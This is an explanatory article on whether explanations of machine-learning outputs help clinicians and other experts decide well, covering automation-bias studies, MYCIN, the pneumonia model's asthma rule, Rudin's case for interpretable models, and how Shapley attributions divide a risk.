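# Do AI explanations help the experts who must act on model outputs?

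## What experts who act on a model's output need to know

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of this research is intended to help *domain experts*, professionals who are trained in the field where a model is used but not in how to build one. The model gives them a score, label or recommendation, and they must decide what to do and are responsible for the result. For example, a physician may have to decide how much weight to give a rising risk score when the patient looks well. A social worker may read a model's score alongside a report of neglect and decide whether someone should visit the family.

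*Clinical decision support* is software that gives health professionals predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of responding US physicians had at least one AI tool in their practice. Most of that use was for summaries and paperwork, but 17% had a tool that assists diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

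Many of these models are *black boxes*, meaning that their users cannot follow how they get from input to output. Researchers have proposed explanations as the remedy, but only a test on experts can show whether those who receive explanations make better decisions than those who do not.

### What opacity puts at risk

An expert who cannot see how a model reached its output may follow it even when it is wrong. Wrong advice can strongly sway even people with the skill to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility,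 and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not measure how much seeing the reasoning behind a suggestion would reduce this effect.

Experts can also fail to benefit from a model that performs well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The trial does not show why access to the model didn't help more.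 The physicians may have distrusted good answers or failed to ask useful questions.

Habit can also lead experts to ignore correct outputs. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about the automatic readings that accompany electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Several had learned early in their training to ignore these readings. The habit is understandable, since most interviewees thought the readings unreliable, but a clinician who ignores every reading also misses the correct ones.

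Experts must also be able to justify their decisions. A doctor who can say only that the model gave a high score can't explain her decision to a patient or answer a colleague who disagrees. Some laws now also make it a duty to understand the output.

### Interpretable models and explanations

One option is to use an *interpretable model* instead of a black box. Such a model, for example a points score or a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to read how each input changes the output. The other option is to keep the black box and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces to account for the output afterwards. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, drew this distinction for medicine and argued that medical experts must be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand.

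Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 34% chance of returning within a month of discharge. Her doctor might see one of the following beside the number.

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output: nine percentage points for two earlier admissions, four for poor kidney function.
- A *heat map* is a feature attribution for images. If the input were a scan, it would colour the regions that most affected the output.
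- *Similar cases* are earlier patients whose records resemble hers, with a note of what happened to them.
- A *counterfactual* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output: with normal kidney function, the estimate would have been 30%.
- A *written explanation* gives reasons in ordinary language, which a language model generates to accompany the prediction.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model used to reach its output. A post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. A written explanation can list the textbook reasons for a high risk when the model based the number on something else. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the expert reads the model itself. However, an interpretable model may still rely on a coincidence in the data, and reading it does not show whether a correlation is causal.

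*Validation* means testing a model's accuracy or effects on cases its builders did not use to make it, ideally in the place where people will use it. It shows how often the output is right, but not why. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, treats predictive accuracy, faithfulness, users' comprehension and benefit to patients as separate properties. Evidence for one is a reason to test the others but cannot replace evidence for them.

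### What an explanation is for

A doctor looking at that 34% might want several conflicting things from an explanation, but researchers often treat the need for explanation as a single need.

An expert who wants to catch a model's error needs a faithful explanation and enough knowledge to check it. If the explanation attributes four points of a score to a kidney test that she knows the laboratory botched, she can discount the score. She also has to open the explanation. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to do so only when the prediction clashed with their own impression of the patient. This habit is efficient, but it misses every case in which the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

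A clinician who accepts a patient's risk score may want to know what to do about it. A feature attribution is less useful for this than it looks, because it describes a contribution to the model's output, not a mechanism in the body. It may list two earlier admissions, which nobody can undo, or kidney problems, which may or may not lead to another hospital stay if treated. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that explanations for clinicians give the supporting evidence, the uncertainty and the relevant limitations, and make clear how the result bears on the immediate decision. For a doctor examining the gut with a camera, that may mean showing the location of the lesion and the features that support competing diagnoses.

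Another purpose of an explanation is to justify the decision to someone else. This is risky because a plausible explanation works nearly as well as a faithful one, and can hide a mistake in the decision it defends. The last purpose is learning. Some of the clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed thought that marking the relevant stretch of an ECG could train junior doctors to read the trace themselves. Others feared that doctors would lose the skill if software only gave them diagnoses.

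### MYCIN and the survey of 1981

The demand for explanations of AI output is older than today's black-box models. MYCIN, a program Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s, advised physicians on identifying and treating infections. It used if-then rules that specialists supplied, each with a weight for the strength of the evidence.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows how a physician could question MYCIN's reasoning. Partway through a consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. She types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the facts already established, which are a gram-negative stain, a rod shape and an ability to grow with or without oxygen. It also prints the rule it is applying. If the patient did *not* acquire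 the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level, to the reason the category matters. Typing HOW moves down a level. The physician picks one of the established facts, and MYCIN prints the rule that produced it or, for the gram stain, a reminder that she entered it herself.

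These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program translated into English the same rules that it ran. But in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the project look back on the work and concede that MYCIN lacked the medical knowledge of why a rule's conclusion follows from its premises. Its answers therefore couldn't show a physician the biology behind a rule, a gap that mattered most for students.

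According to the same chapter, the feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, had added a command to display the current rule in program code, and the group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The chapter gives five reasons for explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It describes debugging as a job for the people who build the system, while the reasons that apply to physicians tend to concern accepting the advice.

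Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible capabilities of a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. Of these physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians who returned a questionnaire by post. The consultant's ability to explain its decisions was rated highest, at 1.42, ahead of access at any time and place (1.14). Two of the lowest ratings went to never making an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never making an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45).

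Teach and Shortliffe went beyond their data when they concluded that physicians would reject a program that gives its advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. The physicians they surveyed did not insist on perfection, but they were never asked to choose between a less accurate program that explained its advice and a more accurate one that did not. More than half of the respondents had also signed up for a course on the subject, and few physicians had ever used the kind of system the survey covered.

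MYCIN never entered routine care, even though it offered explanations. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this largely to practical obstacles. A physician had to find a free terminal and type in laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers, and a consultation could take half an hour or more.

### What exactly the doctor will not accept

By 2017, the reluctant doctor was a common example in machine-learning research. Lipton (2017) observed that researchers constantly invoked doctors but few had asked them what they wanted. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, he attributed the title's complaint to an imaginary researcher, then asked what the doctor won't accept, what she wants instead, whether that is reasonable, and whether any current kind of model could provide it. No explanation method can meet some possible demands. For example, if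 people want the software that decides on loans to understand what a loan is, no attribution will satisfy them.

Researchers have since asked clinicians the question, though not always the clinicians who would use the model. Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, followed a Nordic company that was building a model to grade COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They found that developers, medical specialists, decision makers and the wider audience each needed different explanations. All seven interviewees worked for the company. No hospital had yet tried the product, so the researchers could not interview radiologists or intensive care doctors who had used it.

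What clinicians say they want does not closely match what explanation research produces. Most of the clinicians Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, provided that its accuracy was assured. One emergency physician, already overwhelmed with information, wanted to know less. A few did want explanations, to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, a study about devices that automatically adjust treatment of the nervous system, three of 20 participants spontaneously showed interest in formal methods such as feature rankings or counterfactuals.

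A clinician in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* wanted to know why a cutoff was 15 rather than 20. A feature attribution for a single patient won't explain that, because the tool's designers chose the cutoff. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

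Even if validation shows that a model is right in 80% of similar cases, a doctor still has to judge whether it is right about the patient in front of her. "Provided that its accuracy is assured" is therefore a demanding condition, and it doesn't follow that doctors who have validation can do without explanations.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

*Appropriate reliance* means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means overriding it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates all three from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a doctor can distrust a system and still follow it because she has no time to do anything else.

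An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. An expert who overrides right advice makes an error. When she overrides wrong advice, she finds the correct answer half the time, since there may be several other diagnoses to choose from. Without explanations, she follows 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. She therefore makes 72 correct decisions when the model is right. When it is wrong, she overrides it 14 times and is right in 7 of them, for a total of 79 correct decisions.

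With an explanation that merely persuades, the expert would follow more of both the right and the wrong advice than she would without one, 97% of the right and 60% of the wrong. With an explanation that helps her tell right advice from wrong, she would follow 95% of the right and only 15% of the wrong.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
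|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 6 | 78 | 79 |
| Persuasive explanation | 77.6 | 12 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Discriminating explanation | 76 | 3 | 79 | 84.5 |

The persuasive explanation raises the expert's accuracy from 79 to 81.6, above the model's own 80, but doubles over-reliance. A study that counted only correct decisions would report a success. Yet 12 of her 18.4 remaining errors are now model errors that she was supposed to catch. If those errors are concentrated in one kind of patient, the harm will be too. The discriminating explanation changes which advice she follows but hardly changes how often she follows the model (79 times against 78).

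Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that when a decision has two options, accuracy can rise solely because people follow more advice. Overriding wrong advice always gives the correct answer in such decisions, so the same three rates of following now yield 86, 85.6 and 93 correct decisions. This particular increase in persuasion therefore slightly reduces accuracy. Whether persuasion helps depends on how good the model is and how well the expert does without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss in such experiments into a part that comes from following advice too often or too seldom and a part that comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

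Few experiments have measured whether experts rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested lay people or crowd workers.

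## A pneumonia risk model whose error doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, a team of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely recover at home. Hospital stays were expensive, and patients with mild cases would be more comfortable at home. The team planned for a model to estimate each patient's risk of death and for doctors to use the estimate when deciding whom to admit. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) hoped for a model so simple that a physician could do the calculation on paper.

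In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules, and a logistic regression, which is a standard statistical model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. All eight were good at identifying low-risk patients. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

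### The asthma rule

One of the learned rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The models received only what doctors knew about a patient on admission, so the benefit of the later intensive care appeared in them as a benefit of having asthma.

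Acting on this rule could kill people. A doctor who followed the model would send a patient with asthma home, without the intensive care that had made earlier patients with asthma look low-risk. In a later keynote lecture, Caruana (2017), who had worked on the project, described the care of low-risk patients as antibiotics and a call if they did not feel better.

Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home, which is false here. They had to assume this because their records included nobody treated at home, and it would be unethical to send severely ill patients home at random to find out. For the same reason, the usual test of accuracy could not expose the error. The asthma patients among the 4,352 test cases had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk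 would score well. To replace explanation, validation would have to let the model's advice affect where patients go. Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial, in which some clinicians would use the model and others would decide without it.

The neural network was the most accurate model, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the team considered it too risky to use on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network surely had too. The researchers knew several ways to correct that error, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about errors they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it as a single negative weight that a person could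 change.

This account appeared about two decades after the events. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not report the asthma rule, although the 1997 paper does list as a weakness of neural networks that people cannot easily inspect what a network has learned or add medical expertise to it.

### Reading and editing the model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 records with a newer kind of interpretable model. A *generalized additive model* gives each input its own curve, which shows how the risk changes as that input changes. To make a prediction, the model reads one value off each curve and adds them up. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also allows for pairs of inputs that act together, and gives each chosen pair a surface instead of a curve:

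$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{\text{chosen pairs}} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk, each *f<sub>j</sub>* is the curve for one input, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the surface for one pair. The training procedure fits the curves first. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each one explains, and keeps the best ten. The pneumonia model has 56 terms (46 curves and ten surfaces), and a person can look at all of them.

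One surface shows how the risk of death depends on age and cancer together. The risk rises with age among patients without cancer, as expected, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this, because each curve has the same shape for every patient.

A doctor can read a prediction by adding the model's terms to the log-odds of the average risk. An average risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If nothing else about an 86-year-old patient raises or lowers her risk, her log-odds are −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, which is a risk of 13.6%. If she also has asthma, and the asthma term is −0.3, her odds are multiplied by about 0.74. (Caruana and colleagues graph this term without giving its value,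 so −0.3 is only an illustration.) Her estimated risk falls to 10.4%, because in the model asthma cancels most of the effect of being 86.

A doctor who notices this can edit the term. Setting it to zero returns the patient's risk to 13.6%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one barely changes the average prediction. The doctor can also change the term so that asthma raises the risk. At +0.3, the estimate would be 17.5%. The right value has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. Editing the asthma term also doesn't change the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which many asthma patients have too.

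The other curves showed more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and the data turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120 because the database recorded normal values as zero. Caruana and colleagues describe this as a surprising discovery, but a careful reader could have learned it without any model from a note under the list of variables in the 1997 paper.

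### Accuracy against black boxes

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two black boxes, random forests and LogitBoost, each of which combines many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on a larger task, predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained those models on 195,901 patients and tested them on 100,823, with 3,956 inputs for each patient. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

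| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The additive model with pairs performed best on pneumonia and about as well as the best black box on readmission. The comparison leaves out the neural networks that the team had rejected in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues report that these had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they would match or slightly beat the new model. Even so, a hospital that chose the readable model for pneumonia would have lost almost no accuracy.

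### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued from cases like this one that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that adding post-hoc explanations to a black box is a poor substitute.

Her central argument is that any explanation simpler than a black box must be wrong about it somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. This is a serious problem for a doctor who wants to use the explanation to catch errors, but less serious for one who needs only a partial account, since an explanation can leave things out without being false.

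An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race, among other inputs, to predict COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, a model that includes race could reproduce the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

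She also objected that experts cannot easily combine a black box's score with other information they have. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. A doctor who has learned something about a patient that is not in the record has the same problem. With an additive model, the doctor can see whether the model has already counted it.

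COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin compared it with a machine-learned list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences, and reported similar accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida. She suggested that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also made a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This rule would be useful even to people who reject the rest of her argument, because a hospital could then see how much accuracy, if any, it gains by using a black box.

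Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models take more computation, analyst time and knowledge of the field to build, and that a company cannot easily charge for a model simple enough to fit on an index card.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Rudin called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Her claim was mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns each represent something natural, such as age or blood pressure. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because her team could read the results, they found errors in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

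The original pneumonia study partly supports her. The error rates of its eight models differed by less than one percentage point, and Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a real difference between another model and logistic regression would take a test on about 450,000 patients, on average. But one percentage point matters when the errors are deaths among patients whom a model had marked as likely to survive. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues later compared 11 models and again found a neural network the most accurate. They argued that even small improvements in prediction are worth having for a disease this common and costly.

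Recent results are mixed. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets. But in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an additive model, a larger gap than any between the additive and black-box models in the pneumonia comparison. The same paper found that post-hoc explanations of the black box preserved most of what the interpretable model would have shown, and attributed the loss to inputs that depend on one another. Medical inputs often depend on one another, as asthma and wheezing do.

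Newer interpretable models have narrowed the accuracy gap with black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched black-box models on some. This supports Rudin's position, but it also means that people who chose the older interpretable models often gave up some accuracy.

Even a model with a readable form can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with pairs often learn surfaces too jagged for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. His alternative restricts every surface to a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Models that people can check may therefore be slightly less accurate than the interpretable models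 in most comparisons.

So a trade-off occurs only sometimes. For tables of clinical data it is usually small, and a hospital can measure it by building both kinds of model.

### When a less accurate model may be better

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that if making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy, the loss is usually not justified. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a model helps patients only through what clinicians do with it. If clinicians ignore black boxes and use models they understand, the less accurate model may do more good. The three add that this would give designers a reason to prefer interpretable models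 even if the clinicians' preference were a prejudice.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 75 of 100 cases, a black box in 90 and an interpretable model in 87, and that doctors follow right and wrong advice equally often. If they follow the black box half the time, they will be right in 82.5 cases. If they follow the interpretable model 90% of the time, they will be right in 85.8. They will be right more often with the interpretable model than with the half-followed black box as long as they follow it in more than 62.5% of cases.

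The argument therefore depends on how much more often doctors follow a model they can read. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected good algorithms more often when they found them opaque. They also cite interviews with pathologists, some of whom only wanted software to point out suspicious areas and did not need it to be very accurate. Neither finding shows that doctors make better decisions with an interpretable model than with a more accurate black box.

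### Who finds the error

The people who found the asthma rule were developing models and had time to go through the rules before any patient was at risk. But a clinician on a night shift would see one patient and one prediction, and would have no particular reason to inspect how the model treats asthma.

The display that Caruana and colleagues suggest for predictions could make errors harder for doctors to spot. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and they recommend sorting these for each patient from the one that raises risk most to the one that lowers it most. They print the top six for three example patients. This is a sensible way to show a doctor why a patient is at high risk. But a term that wrongly *lowers* risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model, would be at the far end of the list, and a doctor who read only the first few lines would not see it. The paper reports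 no test of whether clinicians can find such errors.

Doctors reading a model also spot errors most easily when the errors contradict what they already know. The asthma rule stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. If hospital practice had exaggerated a danger that doctors already believed in, the curve would have looked correct to them. People are also good at finding reasons for a pattern once they have seen it. The pneumonia model's risk jumps at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement or a change of health insurance might be responsible. They say that they do not know, and that the jump might come from chance or another variable.

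They also warn against reading any of the curves as causes, because adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change the shape of some of the other curves. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a newer additive model built from rules, also warns that its rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that nobody should use them as diagnostic thresholds without checking them against knowledge of the field. Image models pick up similar coincidences, which are harder to spot. In the pneumonia case, the model showed that asthma went with survival, but someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to work out why.

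### Experiments with people who use readable models

The best-known experiment on this question tested lay people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who saw the workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. Estimating apartment prices is very different from treating patients, and these participants had no professional knowledge to check the model against.

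*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Oxford in which nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model was a neural network, since additive models do not suit raw images. It was of a type that Rudin helped to develop, which compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training. It can show users the matching parts, so they can see, for example, that this fetus looks like an earlier one of about 30 weeks. The model uses these comparisons to calculate its estimate, so they are not a post-hoc explanation, although the display left out some of the less important ones.

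The clinicians worked through 65 images in each of three stages, with at least a day between stages. They first estimated the age on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the matching images that served as explanations. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding the explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

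Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which they defined as moving towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate, and not moving towards it when it was further away. Clinicians relied appropriately in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. They became slightly more confident when they saw explanations, but their stated trust in the model did not rise.

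Individual results varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to have improved, but a hospital could not use those later opinions to decide in advance who should see explanations.

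With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of a day or two. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of the small improvement in the last one. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. None of the participants had been trained to judge age by eye, so they may have known too little to check the model's comparisons, whereas any doctor could have checked the claim that asthma protects against death from pneumonia.

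The clinicians' comments suggest that the explanations often didn't match how they look at a scan. One said the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image she was judging. Another, whose average error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model's opinion and stopped looking at its predictions. A third, whose accuracy hardly changed, wrote that they needed no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate.

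## Intensive care clinicians shown explanations that contradict each other

A hospital that adds post-hoc explanations to a black-box model has to choose an explanation method, and two reputable methods can give different reasons for the same output. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed conflicting reasons to people who work in intensive care and asked for their reactions.

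Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units took part in interviews between February and July 2024. Half had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used clinical decision support, though none that ran on AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. The interviews ended with two cases drawn from a Queensland hospital's records.

In both cases a model had warned that a patient would deteriorate, which it defined as setting off the hospital's early warning score within the next eight hours. The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The screen showed the patient's recent vital signs and the three factors that each of two attribution methods ranked as contributing most to the prediction. Every prediction shown was correct. In the first case, method 1 ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm first, while method 2 left it out of its top three.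 In the second case, both methods listed the triggering sign, but at different ranks.

Rahman and colleagues treat a match with the triggering vital sign as a mark of a correct explanation. This is a fair test of whether an explanation points a nurse towards the right problem, but not of whether it is faithful. The model may have predicted a fall in blood pressure because the patient was breathing faster, in which case a faithful explanation would name breathing rather than blood pressure.

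### Why the contradiction worried few of them

Most participants did not mind that the explanations differed. One senior doctor could think of many occasions when different evidence had led to the same conclusion. Six participants put more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong.

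This attitude makes sense at a bedside, because the alert only requires someone to examine the patient, and the examination will be much the same whichever list of factors came with it. It makes less sense when checking the prediction is slow or invasive, or when the explanation is supposed to help choose a treatment. The participants also made accurate predictions a condition, since too many false alarms would destroy their trust. The predictions were accurate in both cases they saw.

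Some clinicians were less comfortable with the disagreement. The senior doctor who saw no problem with it also said that information out of context could make a clinician less certain. A neonatal specialist preferred method 2 in one case because it "fits with my ground truth". Twelve of the 14 said that agreement with their own thinking affects their trust. Such agreement does not show which of two explanations describes the model, though it is a natural way to choose between them.

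Participants wanted explanations mainly for difficult decisions. A paediatric nurse said a suggestion to move a patient to another bed hardly needs explaining, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia in someone who might have chronic lung disease instead. Two participants thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and ten asked for useful data such as trends in vital signs. One nurse said everybody already knows that a long hospital stay brings complications.

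Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once staff have learned that it works. This is plausible, but none of the participants had used an AI tool for such decisions, and the researchers interviewed each of them only once. The conclusion is therefore a prediction about a change that nobody has yet observed in this group.

### How attribution methods divide up a risk

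Two methods can explain the same model correctly and still give conflicting results, because inputs often affect the model's output jointly. Suppose a model uses two findings, low blood pressure and high lactate, to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Findings | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
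| High lactate only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 15% |
| Both | 40% |

A patient with both high lactate and low blood pressure has a risk 30 percentage points higher than a patient with neither. High lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 5. The other 15 appear only when the two occur together, and attribution methods differ in how they assign those 15 points.

The best-known solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its players, and a popular method called SHAP applies this rule to the inputs of a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the share of input *i* as

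$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* if the inputs arrive in random order. An input's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes to the output over all possible orders of arrival.

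Two findings can be added in only two orders. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and blood pressure then raises it to 40%. If blood pressure comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 15%, and lactate then raises it to 40%. Lactate's share is the average of 10 and 25 points, or 17.5. Blood pressure's share is the average of 20 and 5 points, or 12.5. The two shares add up to 30 points, and each includes half of the joint 15 points.

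Another method starts with the full case and removes one finding at a time. Without high lactate, the risk drops from 40% to 15%, so lactate scores 25. Without low blood pressure, it drops to 20%, so blood pressure scores 20. The scores add up to 45, more than the whole increase, because this method counts the joint 15 points in full for each finding. Both methods describe the same model, but Shapley values divide up the increase, while removal shows how much lower the estimate would be if one finding were normal. A doctor who used the Shapley value for lactate to judge how much a normal lactate would lower the estimate would understate the drop by 7.5 points.

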